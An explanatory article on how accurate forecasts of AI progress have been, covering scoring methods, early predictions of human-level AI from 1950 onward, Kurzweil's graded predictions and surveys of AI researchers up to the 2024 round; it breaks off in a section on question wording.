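# How reliable forecasts of AI progress have been, and why they fail

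## How AI forecasts are made and judged

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, and by when. People have made such forecasts since the early days of the computer, in lectures, surveys and tournaments, and more recently on public websites such as Metaculus, where users post probabilities on set questions. Governments, investors and laboratories plan around these forecasts. The biggest question is when AI will reach "human level", a loose label for matching people across most intellectual work.

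Early forecasts of human-level AI expected it too soon. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, went back to the original texts and concluded that some founders of the field, including Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, thought it might be only a few decades away. Many recent forecasts of test scores, however, have been too low. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy) assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the AI results that later occurred, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Some recent forecasts have been too high. One forecaster expected a system to reach 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, by the end of 2025, but the high score listed in *2025 in AI predictions* is 37.2%.

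Lowering or raising all forecasts of AI progress would therefore improve some and worsen others. This mixed record may also come partly from how people score forecasts, so it makes sense to check the scoring before looking for causes in the forecasters.

### Four kinds of forecast

A *timeline forecast* estimates when human-level AI will arrive, as a single year or as probabilities spread over many years. A *benchmark forecast* estimates the highest score any AI system will have reached by a certain date on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to compare systems.

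A *conditional forecast* applies only if a stated condition is met. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, provided that someone built it within the next hundred years. If no such machine exists by 2059, the condition will have failed and nobody can count the guess as wrong. Planners would still like more forecasts of this type. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and the human authors checked, argues that a probability alone is of little help to someone choosing a policy, who needs to know how the timeline would change under different investment or diplomatic choices.

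A *resource estimate* is an estimate of what human-level AI would require, usually in computing operations, and is often based on the human brain. To get a date from it, the forecaster must also predict when somebody will be able to afford that much computing. The estimate is also hard to check, because a working machine would show that the amount of computing it used was enough, but not whether a tenth of that would have been enough too.

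Forecasters reach these numbers by judgement, statistics or a mixture of the two. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) counts surveys, prediction markets and tournaments among the judgemental techniques, and describes trend extrapolation, which continues a measured past rate of change, as the most common statistical one. In the paper's best example, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig used the 1995 edition of their AI textbook to plot the ratings of the top chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly expected a program to pass Garry Kasparov in 1997. Human-level AI has no equivalent of the chess rating scale, which runs from weak programs up to the world champion, so forecasters have no obvious line to extend.

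### What counts as human-level

A timeline forecast depends heavily on the wording of the event. A 2023 survey of AI researchers asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. The survey also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the answers gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to economic deployment, but that explanation fits poorly with a question about what machines *could* do. Occupations are made of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see why it would take decades more before they could do every occupation. Much of the gap probably comes from the phrasing.

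Experts who answer the same question can have different events in mind. In interviews described in AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), the researcher Pei Wang took "roughly as good as humans" to mean a machine that processes information on roughly human principles, whatever its abilities. Nils Nilsson rephrased the question as one about machines doing around 80% of human jobs as well as people do. If the interviewer had asked only for a year, the two answers would have looked comparable. The word "predict" is also ambiguous, since someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2080 could honestly give either year as a prediction.

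### Resolution, calibration and the Brier score

*Resolution* means judging how a forecast turned out, using criteria fixed in advance. A 1977 forecast that the average American car would do 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is easy to resolve. It is almost impossible to resolve a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, partly because it is unclear whether a program that did well only on IQ tests would count. Muehlhauser (2019) collected both examples in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* while looking for usable records of forecasts ten or more years ahead, and found very little. Even people who know about this problem run into it, as Miles Brundage did when he scored his own AI forecasts for 2017 and struggled to resolve one that predicted "impressive" progress.

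A platform that must rule yes or no on "human-level AI" needs strict criteria, so it replaces the broad idea with a list of checkable feats, which is usually easier to achieve. Sarma and colleagues suspect that this makes the dates on such platforms earlier than those from surveys.

A forecast also needs a stated confidence. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) cites an earlier review in which about 38% of technology forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of those looking further ahead. These success rates alone don't show how good the forecasters were. As Muehlhauser points out, being right half the time is a poor result for someone who claimed 90% confidence but a good one for someone who claimed 50%.

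*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts. A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about how individual events will turn out, for instance by giving heads a 50% chance on every toss of a fair coin.

The *Brier score* also rewards forecasters for giving probabilities closer to 0 or 1 when they have grounds to. For each question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better.

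Suppose a forecaster says in January that there is a 70% chance some AI system will reach 80% on a named mathematics test by 31 December. The forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if a system does and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if none does, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25 either way, so by saying 70% the forecaster risks a worse score for the chance of a better one.

Squaring the error removes any gain from exaggeration. If a forecaster believes 70% and reports *g*, the expected score is 0.7(1 − *g*)² + 0.3*g*², which rearranges to 0.21 + (*g* − 0.7)². This is lowest, and therefore best, only when *g* is 0.7. Reporting either 90% or 50% raises the expected score from 0.21 to 0.25. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting what they believe. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) proves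 that this property can fail for events with no scheduled date, if forecasters are rewarded when the event happens and value earlier rewards more.

### Bias and noise

Forecasts can be wrong because of *bias*, which is error in one direction, or *noise*, which is scatter. Suppose an event happens in 2030. Three forecasters who predicted 2019, 2020 and 2021 were all about ten years early, so their forecasts have a large bias but little noise. Three others who predicted 2010, 2030 and 2050 have no bias as a group, because their errors cancel, but someone who picked one of them at random to rely on had a two-in-three chance of being off by 20 years. Averaging many forecasts reduces noise but not any bias they share.

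Predictions of when human-level AI will arrive are very noisy. They differ by about a century, which AI Impacts takes as proof that many of them are wrong. Predictions near the middle could still be informative.

Forecasts can appear unbiased overall when errors in opposite directions cancel. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined 69 resolved questions and found no bias when he pooled them. When he split them by subject, he found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Overall, the forecasts beat chance only narrowly. Prieto also doubted that some of the questions had much to do with AI, because the computing ones mostly concerned supercomputers that run numerical simulations.

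### Simple rules to beat

A Brier score of 0.1 would be excellent on hard questions but poor on easy ones. Anyone can achieve a good record by making safe predictions, such as Muehlhauser's example that "in ten years, world population will be larger than 5 billion". Evaluators therefore usually check whether the forecaster outperforms a rule that requires no insight, applied to the same questions.

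Two simple rules are adequate baselines for judging most forecasts. "No change" predicts that next year's figure will equal this year's, and "continue the trend" predicts that it will move by the same amount as it did last year. Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 35% last year and 50% this year, and a forecaster expects 70% next year. If the actual score is 80%, the forecast was 10 points too low, but it was still closer than "continue the trend" (65%) or "no change" (50%). A forecast of 60% would also have been too low, but it would have been less accurate than "continue the trend". Without the comparison, a reader could not tell that the first forecast was useful and the second was not.

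Both rules are harder to beat than they sound. In the 2022 tournament, which also covered subjects such as climate and nuclear weapons, individual forecasters did not beat either rule, partly because many of the quantities changed slowly or kept to their trends. Farmer and Lafond, in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), tested trend forecasts on past data for many technologies and found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend implied, though the data were much thinner.

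Yes-or-no milestones may have no trend to continue, so scorers have to improvise a comparison. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* shuffled the experts' forecasts at random among the milestones. The shuffled forecasts got a Brier score of 0.31, worse than the 0.25 anyone would get by answering 50% to every question. The scorer took the comparison as slight evidence that the experts had known which areas of AI would advance fastest. Calling the evidence slight seems right, because the comparison used only one random shuffle.

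### Forecasts that have not expired

This scoring works only once a forecast's outcome is known. Most of the interesting forecasts of human-level AI can't be scored yet, and those that can are an unrepresentative sample. A forecast that gives too early a date can be marked wrong when that date passes, but one that gives too late a date can't be marked wrong until human-level AI arrives, which may be decades away.

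Imagine five people who in 1990 each named a year for human-level AI, and imagine that it will in fact arrive in 2040.

| Predicted year | Verdict in 2026 | Verdict in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Wrong, too early | 30 years early |
| 2025 | Wrong, too early | 15 years early |
| 2040 | Still open | Right |
| 2055 | Still open | 15 years late |
| 2070 | Still open | 30 years late |

The five predictions have no bias as a group, because their errors add up to zero. But only two of them are settled by 2026, and both gave dates that were too early. A critic who checks the settled predictions that year would judge both correctly, but may well conclude that people who predict AI are far too optimistic, because the three predictions that would balance them can't be checked yet.

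A fair count includes predictions whose dates have not yet passed, which here means that at least two of the five were too early. If the five had instead named 1995, 2000, 2005, 2010 and 2070, four would have expired by now, and the middle prediction would be too early whatever happened next. A group as a whole was over-optimistic if more than half of its dates have passed without the event. The assessment also depends on whether the forecasters gave probabilities. Someone who put 10% on human-level AI by 2025 has a Brier score of 0.01, close to the perfect score of 0.

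Collections of yes-or-no questions can be distorted in the opposite direction. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten unrelated breakthroughs a 10% chance of happening by 2035, and those probabilities are exactly right. One breakthrough happens in 2025. The site settles that question at once and leaves the other nine open. A researcher who downloads the settled questions in 2026 sees only a 10% forecast for an event that happened, which makes the forecaster look far too cautious.

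In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) demonstrated this bias by simulating 100,000 random events and a forecaster who knew the true probability of each. The perfect forecasts appeared too low at every check until the last deadline had passed. He then looked at 2,018 resolved events on Metaculus, of which only 35 had deadlines later than the day he collected the data. Including those 35 raised the apparent frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points.

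These distortions match both halves of the puzzle, since they make bare dates look too early and probabilities look too low. On Lehmann's figures, the second effect is too small to explain a large miss, though it would be larger in a collection made up mostly of open-ended milestones. He recommends leaving out every question whose deadline is still in the future, even if the answer is already known. A better remedy, he suggests, is to ask forecasters for a probability for each year, so that part of the forecast can be checked as time passes. The problem affects questions about when something will first happen, such as an AI system winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but not questions about the best score on a fixed day, which settle on that day whether the score is high or low.

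## Predictions of human-level AI from 1950 to 2012

Most of the dates that the first AI researchers predicted for human-level AI have passed, so anyone can now check them. Establishing what the researchers actually said is harder, because later writers tend to repeat the predictions without the surrounding text. Muehlhauser tracked down many of the originals for his 2016 history and often found that they didn't match the later accounts.

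### What the founders predicted

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reports that he predicted a 30% pass rate by 2000. Later in the paper, his forecast is listed as a prediction that an AI would pass the test by 2000. This is a much stronger claim, since a machine with a 30% pass rate still fails most of the time.

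Herbert Simon told an audience in 1957 that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". He added that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. He gave no year for this, but he predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion and a computer would write music that critics would find beautiful. The chess deadline passed in 1967, thirty years before a computer beat Garry Kasparov.

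I. J. Good repeatedly revised his forecast for AI. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. He expected it to design better machines, setting off an "explosion" after which nobody would need to work. In 1962 he changed the date to 1978 and estimated the cost at $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine with the potential of a human baby to cost many times more, and one with the potential of the baby Newton to cost only slightly more again.

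By 1965 Good was saying only that an "ultraintelligent machine", far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, was "more probable than not" before the end of the century. His 1970 estimate was 1994, plus or minus ten years. He had thus put human-level AI or something beyond it 20 years away in 1959, 16 years away in 1962 and 24 years away in 1970. The machine he had in mind changed somewhat over that time, but all these dates have passed, including 2004, the end of his 1970 range.

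Marvin Minsky made a vaguer prediction in 1961, when he was 33: "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." They had not done so when he died in 2016, but the word "may" makes the prediction hard to mark wrong. He was more definite in 1967, when he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that forecast failed in the 1990s.

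John McCarthy, who helped found the field at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, is known for a much more cautious forecast. He said in 1977 that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and would take "five to 500 years", a range so wide that the forecast cannot be proved wrong until 2477. Muehlhauser looked for an earlier source for the remark and found none, so it tells us little about what McCarthy believed in the 1960s. Other evidence suggests he was then as hopeful as Simon and Minsky. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy started Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of "building a fully intelligent machine in a decade", and McCarthy himself said in 2006 that the Dartmouth workshop had fallen short of his expectations because "AI is harder than we thought".

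### Two famous quotations

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that this line, which on its own sounds like a forecast of human-level AI by 1980, comes from a passage about which jobs people would still be doing by then. Simon expected comparative advantage to decide this. Machines would take the jobs where their productivity was highest relative to people's, and people would keep the rest, even those a machine could do. He thought people's jobs would include operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on meeting customers face to face.

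The 1980 that Simon predicted would therefore not have counted as high-level machine intelligence, because people would still have been cheaper than machines in many jobs. This makes his prediction less extreme, but it was still wrong. Comparative advantage determines only who gets a job. Simon's prediction was about what machines would be able to do, and in 1980 they were nowhere near able to do all the work people could.

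The other quotation comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person". The reporter, Brad Darrach, wrote that Minsky had promised "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, and that within months the machine would teach itself to the level of a genius. Minsky denied having said this when he saw it in print, and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up". By then the prediction had failed, which gave him a reason to disown it, but he had first denied the quotation before anyone could know whether the prediction would come true.

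Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but according to the historian Daniel Crevier, it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, one of the researchers Darrach visited, said that the team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach and that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context.

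Minsky could still have said something similar, since he was clearly optimistic in 1967. But "within a generation" is much longer than "three to eight years", and the only source for the shorter forecast is a reporter whose interviewees accused him of inventing quotations.

### Doubters at the time

Some well-informed people disagreed with the optimists. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, but in 1963 he thought that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, that his sceptical picture of computing was "almost completely false". Pierce answered him point by point and did not change his mind. Pierce asked "how long do we have to wait?" when Minsky said he would bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually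 read handwriting faster than a person.

The most thorough critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who compared the field to alchemy in his 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) compares his report with the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop. The four researchers who wrote the proposal included some of the best-qualified people in computing. They broke the problem into sensible parts and expected "a significant advance" on at least one in a single summer. Their topics included language, abstraction and self-improving machines, all of which turned out to be far harder than they thought.

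Although Dreyfus had no background in computing, he saw that the programs of the time could not handle ambiguity and context, and that early successes in AI tended to lead to big claims and then to disappointment. He was wrong to suggest that digital computers were already close to their limit. Credentials would have been a poor guide to which of the two documents was more accurate.

Muehlhauser thinks the optimists might have persuaded him at the time if he had done less than 15 hours of reading, but that after more than 40 hours he would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce. He admits that hindsight makes this hard to judge. He also notes that most early AI papers contained nothing about timing, and that sceptics may have had less reason than optimists to write down their views. A 1972 survey covered a wider group, and 42% of the computer scientists who answered thought human-level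 AI was more than 50 years away.

### After 1973

Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. Around the end of that period, the American defence research agency DARPA cut its spending on AI, and a critical report by James Lighthill led the British government to end its support for AI research in all but two universities. Historians disagree about when the mood changed. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig date the disappointments from 1966, when an American committee saw no immediate prospect of machine translation of scientific texts, while Nils Nilsson calls the decade from 1975 a boom. But according to the histories Muehlhauser read, most researchers had realised by the mid-1970s how hard the problem was. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive within a few decades.

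Investment surged again, from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Most of the excitement was about *expert systems*, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow job. One of them, R1, prepared customers' computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Some of the people involved had bigger ambitions, and in 1981 Japan announced a ten-year plan to build "intelligent computers". But senior AI researchers mostly urged caution. At a 1984 panel, they introduced the term "AI winter" to warn of what would happen if the field promised too much.

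If the boom had been about human-level AI, people would probably have published dates for it. The collection of predictions that Muehlhauser consulted has only three from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were based on projected growth in computing power and had little to do with expert systems. The collection is far from complete, so this is only modest evidence against the popular story that AI researchers have promised human-level AI every decade and failed every time. The clearest failures come from a handful of people, most of them writing before 1971.

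### Ninety-five dated predictions

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), began the collection by searching for published predictions about AI going back to 1950. They found 257. Many gave no date, because they argued that AI was impossible or described what it would be like. Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 study analysed the other 95, which gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive.

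To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. For a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down. If a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median expert's prediction. Some forecasters gave dates only for partial AI or superintelligent AI, and he left these unadjusted because there were few of them and roughly equal numbers of each kind. He had to use his judgement to convert phrases such as "within thirty years" to a single year.

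This method can misrepresent what a forecaster meant. For McCarthy's "five to 500 years", it would give 2229. AI Impacts, a research group that later reworked the data, noted that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, yet the method could place them 50 years apart. The group's *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* instead records the earliest year by which each person implied that AI was more likely than not. It also removes duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries, and adds a few predictions, for a total of 65. The median date is 2037 by this measure and 2030 by Armstrong's.

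Predictions commonly differed by fifty years, and the standard deviation was 26 years even without the dates after 2100. Forecasters most often chose a date about twenty years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 of the predictions as coming from experts, and 21 of those (34%) were for 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. Of the 33 non-expert predictions, 13 fell in the same range. A common explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but too far away for the forecast to be proved wrong during their career.

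Armstrong and Sotala described the clustering among experts as weak evidence that experts prefer dates about twenty years away. They were more worried about 15 predictions that had already failed, most of them from before the AI winter. These had also clustered around twenty years ahead, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that the newer predictions shared the same biases.

This inference has several problems. Estimates of anything tend to cluster somewhere, and a forecast of "twenty years" could have been wrong in 1965 and right in 2010. The failed predictions are also a skewed sample. The blog post *AI timeline predictions* explains that early sceptics tended to call AI impossible, which left no date to record, while later sceptics were more willing to say "in a century or two". The collection therefore has no prediction from before the 1990s with a date more than fifty years ahead.

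Testing the idea that human-level AI is *always* twenty years away requires evidence from many decades, and this collection has little of it. AI Impacts found that forecasters before and after 2000 expected human-level AI about equally far in the future, but most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so the similarity isn't surprising. However, all six predictions from before 1980 were for less than 30 years ahead, the median for the whole collection. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would do so is 1 in 64, or 1.6%. This supports the view that the founders were unusually optimistic, though it doesn't show that later forecasters were.

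It is also too early to conclude that the predictions as a whole were too optimistic. As Armstrong interprets them, the median predicted date is 2030, so as of 2026 fewer than half of the predicted dates have passed.

### The Maes–Garreau law

Another popular theory is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed this in 2007 and named it the Maes–Garreau law after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Maes had reportedly collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and found that the dates matched the years when the forecasters would turn seventy. Kelly heard this second-hand, and according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, nobody kept the data.

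Armstrong and Sotala tested the theory on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's year of death. Only 12 of them (22%) put human-level AI within five years of that estimate.

Chance alone could produce about as many predictions near the forecasters' expected deaths as have been observed. A 45-year-old who expects to live to 80 and picks a year at random from the next 55 has a 20% chance of landing within five years of their expected death. The Maes-Garreau law also implies that older people should predict AI sooner, since a 30-year-old would put it about 50 years away and a 70-year-old only ten. AI Impacts found almost no relationship between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait, with a correlation of −0.017. The law might still hold for predictions about copying minds, which could save a person's life more directly than human-level AI would.

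### The spreadsheet error

The 2012 study's most widely noticed result, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet didn't record who was an expert. Its "expert authority" column was one of several describing how the forecaster had arrived at the date. This column marked 62 predictions and left 33 unmarked, exactly the numbers of experts and non-experts in the paper. Sotala thought the column had been mistaken for a record of who was an expert.

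The label "expert" seems to have covered experts who gave a date without explaining it, and non-experts who relied on what experts told them. An AI researcher who supported a date with a model would therefore have counted as a non-expert. Darrach, the *Life* reporter, was among the "experts", while the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter were not. Good, Moravec and three others were in both groups because they had explained only some of their predictions.

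We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether expertise matters. At most, it shows that people who explained their predictions chose similar dates to people who didn't. The 2014 paper by Armstrong and colleagues repeats the claim and has the same problem. The predictions still cluster around twenty years ahead, because the cluster doesn't depend on the labels. Of the 95 predictions in the two groups combined, 34 (36%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead. But this is a pattern in published predictions generally, so the figure of 21 of 62 should no longer be quoted as a fact about experts.

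AI Impacts also separated forecasters who work specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning human-level AI, from other AI researchers. Armstrong then calculated how many years away each group tended to place AGI.

| Group | Median date, predictions since 2000 | People, since 2000 | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 13 | 54% | 8% |
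| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 16 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 6 | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 2101 | 6 | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers expected human-level AI 18 years earlier than other AI researchers did, and people outside AGI, AI and futurism expected it decades later still. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* offers two possible reasons. Some groups may know more than others, or people who expect human-level AI soon may be more likely to work on it. The table can't show which is right, and some groups have only six people, so a few different answers could change their medians a lot. AI Impacts also hadn't checked whether the AGI researchers had made their predictions earlier.

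The forecasters also had a lot of contact with one another. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions in the edited collection came from three sources. Five were by the earliest AI scientists. Eighteen were by a close group of futurists who met in the 1990s, largely through mailing lists about the future of technology, and 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. MIRI, which paid for the search for predictions, was connected to these circles too. One of the futurists had co-founded it, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website it had created. A search through the machine learning community might have found quite different dates.

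The 65 predictions therefore carry much less information than 65 independent ones would. They show that the earliest forecasters were unusually hopeful, but they are poor evidence of what AI researchers in general believed.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made many specific predictions for fixed dates. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the technology of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Most of the predictions for 2009 and 2019 were about computers and how people would use them, so readers can check them without waiting for human-level AI.

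Armstrong organised the grading of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. He split them into 172 statements and recruited volunteers online, nine of whom graded them. Each volunteer received the statements in a random order and rated as many as they were willing to on a five-point scale from true to false, for a total of 531 ratings. Under the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details*, graders were to count a prediction as true if it had come true in the United States by 2011, two years after the target date. They were to read words such as "routinely" as a reader in 1999 would have, and to give no benefit of the doubt where the meaning was unclear. They were not to mark a prediction down for being obvious.

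In 2020, 34 volunteers graded 105 statements about 2019 on the same scale, as *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* had asked them to. The table compares the results for 2009, from Armstrong and colleagues, with those for 2019, from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

| Rating | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
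| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

The share of Kurzweil's predictions rated at least weakly true fell from 42% for those made ten years ahead to 24% for those made twenty years ahead. The review that Kott and Perconti cited found a similar drop for technology forecasts made more than ten years ahead. Many of Kurzweil's worst misses for 2019 were about virtual reality. He expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images realistic enough to make people think the caller was in the room. He also expected a "fully convincing" artificial sense of touch to be widely available.

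Kurzweil rated his own predictions far more generously. He published a review, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, in 2010. At different times he has claimed that 102 of 108, or 127 of 147, of his predictions for 2009 were correct. He called 89 of the 108 "entirely correct" and most of the others "essentially" so, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. Independent graders disagreed with one another, but all found a much smaller share correct than he did. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that a second group of volunteers, who could choose which statements to grade, rated only 30% at least weakly true. Alex Knapp of *Forbes* also found most of the predictions wrong, according to The New Atlantis.

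The gap may come partly from how each side counted predictions. If four statements depend on one mistaken assumption, a grader who separates them records four failures, while Kurzweil could count them as one. Splitting can also help Kurzweil by giving him credit for predicting that something would stay the same. He predicted that "intelligent roads" would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true.

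Armstrong and colleagues consider 42% impressive because many of the predictions were specific. That may be right, but nobody graded another futurist's 1999 predictions by the same rules, so it is hard to tell how well an ordinary well-informed person would have done. They also conclude that Kurzweil's method, which projects steady exponential growth in computing, deserves more trust than his judgement, since he seems to learn little from his mistakes. The later results for his 2019 predictions suggest that even the method is a weak guide to which products people will be using in twenty years. His best-known prediction about AI, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, has three years left to come true.

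## What surveys of AI researchers predicted

Most of the predictions in MIRI's collection came from people who chose to publish them. Survey organisers choose whom to ask, so they also hear from researchers who would not have volunteered a prediction.

In 1972, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists, and 42% of them put human-level AI more than 50 years away. The other 58% expected it by 2022, which was too optimistic.

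*Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) identifies 19 surveys about when human-level AI would arrive. Most of the aggregate forecasts fell between 2035 and 2050. One of the best-known surveys is by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who questioned 170 people in 2012 and 2013, some of them at conferences on AGI. The median respondent gave 2040 as the year by which there would be a 50% chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

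### Surveys since 2016

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) more strictly, as covering every task and not just most professions. In 2016 they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, and 352 replied. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. The nine years ended in 2025 without HLMI, which was the likely outcome given a 10% chance.

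The "median year" in these surveys is the year when the average of the respondents' probability curves reaches 50%, not the middle answer. Each respondent gives three points, such as the years by which they think HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The survey team fits a smooth curve to each person's points and then averages the curves year by year. The resulting median year may not match what anyone believes. If half the respondents were certain of 2030 and the other half were certain of 2130, the average would reach 50% in 2030 and stay there for a century. The fitted curves also all reach 100% eventually, even for a respondent who thinks HLMI may never arrive.

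AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore recommends reporting at least two points on the probability curve. Its suggested summary, which combines answers to the questions about tasks and occupations, gives full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed a new sample from the same two conferences in 2019. They asked when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This should be easier to reach than HLMI, but the combined forecast was 2060, almost the same as in the 2016 survey.

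AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022, 2023 and December 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which drew on six publication venues instead of two. The group published the latest round as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026, more than 18 months after collecting the answers. Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the main results.

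| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2019 (looser definition) | 296 | 2060 | 41 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

AI Impacts originally reported the 2022 date as 2059 and revised it slightly after cleaning the data. Either way, the predicted date barely changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The change in venues doesn't seem to explain the shift, since Grace and colleagues found that it had no notable effect on opinion.

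Forecasts for individual tasks moved much less. Both surveys asked about the same 32 tasks, and the expected date moved one year earlier on average, though for 11 tasks it moved later. Respondents already expected machines to do most of the 32 tasks within about ten years, so these dates had less room to move earlier. Even so, they don't seem to have based their forecasts of when machines would do everything on when they expected machines to do particular tasks.

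### Different wordings, different dates

The AI Impacts surveys randomly assigned respondents to one of two kinds of question. Some were asked for the year by which HLMI would have a given chance of arriving, and others were asked for the chance that it would arrive by a given year. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 could express that in either form. If researchers had settled views, both groups would give roughly the same curve of probability over time.

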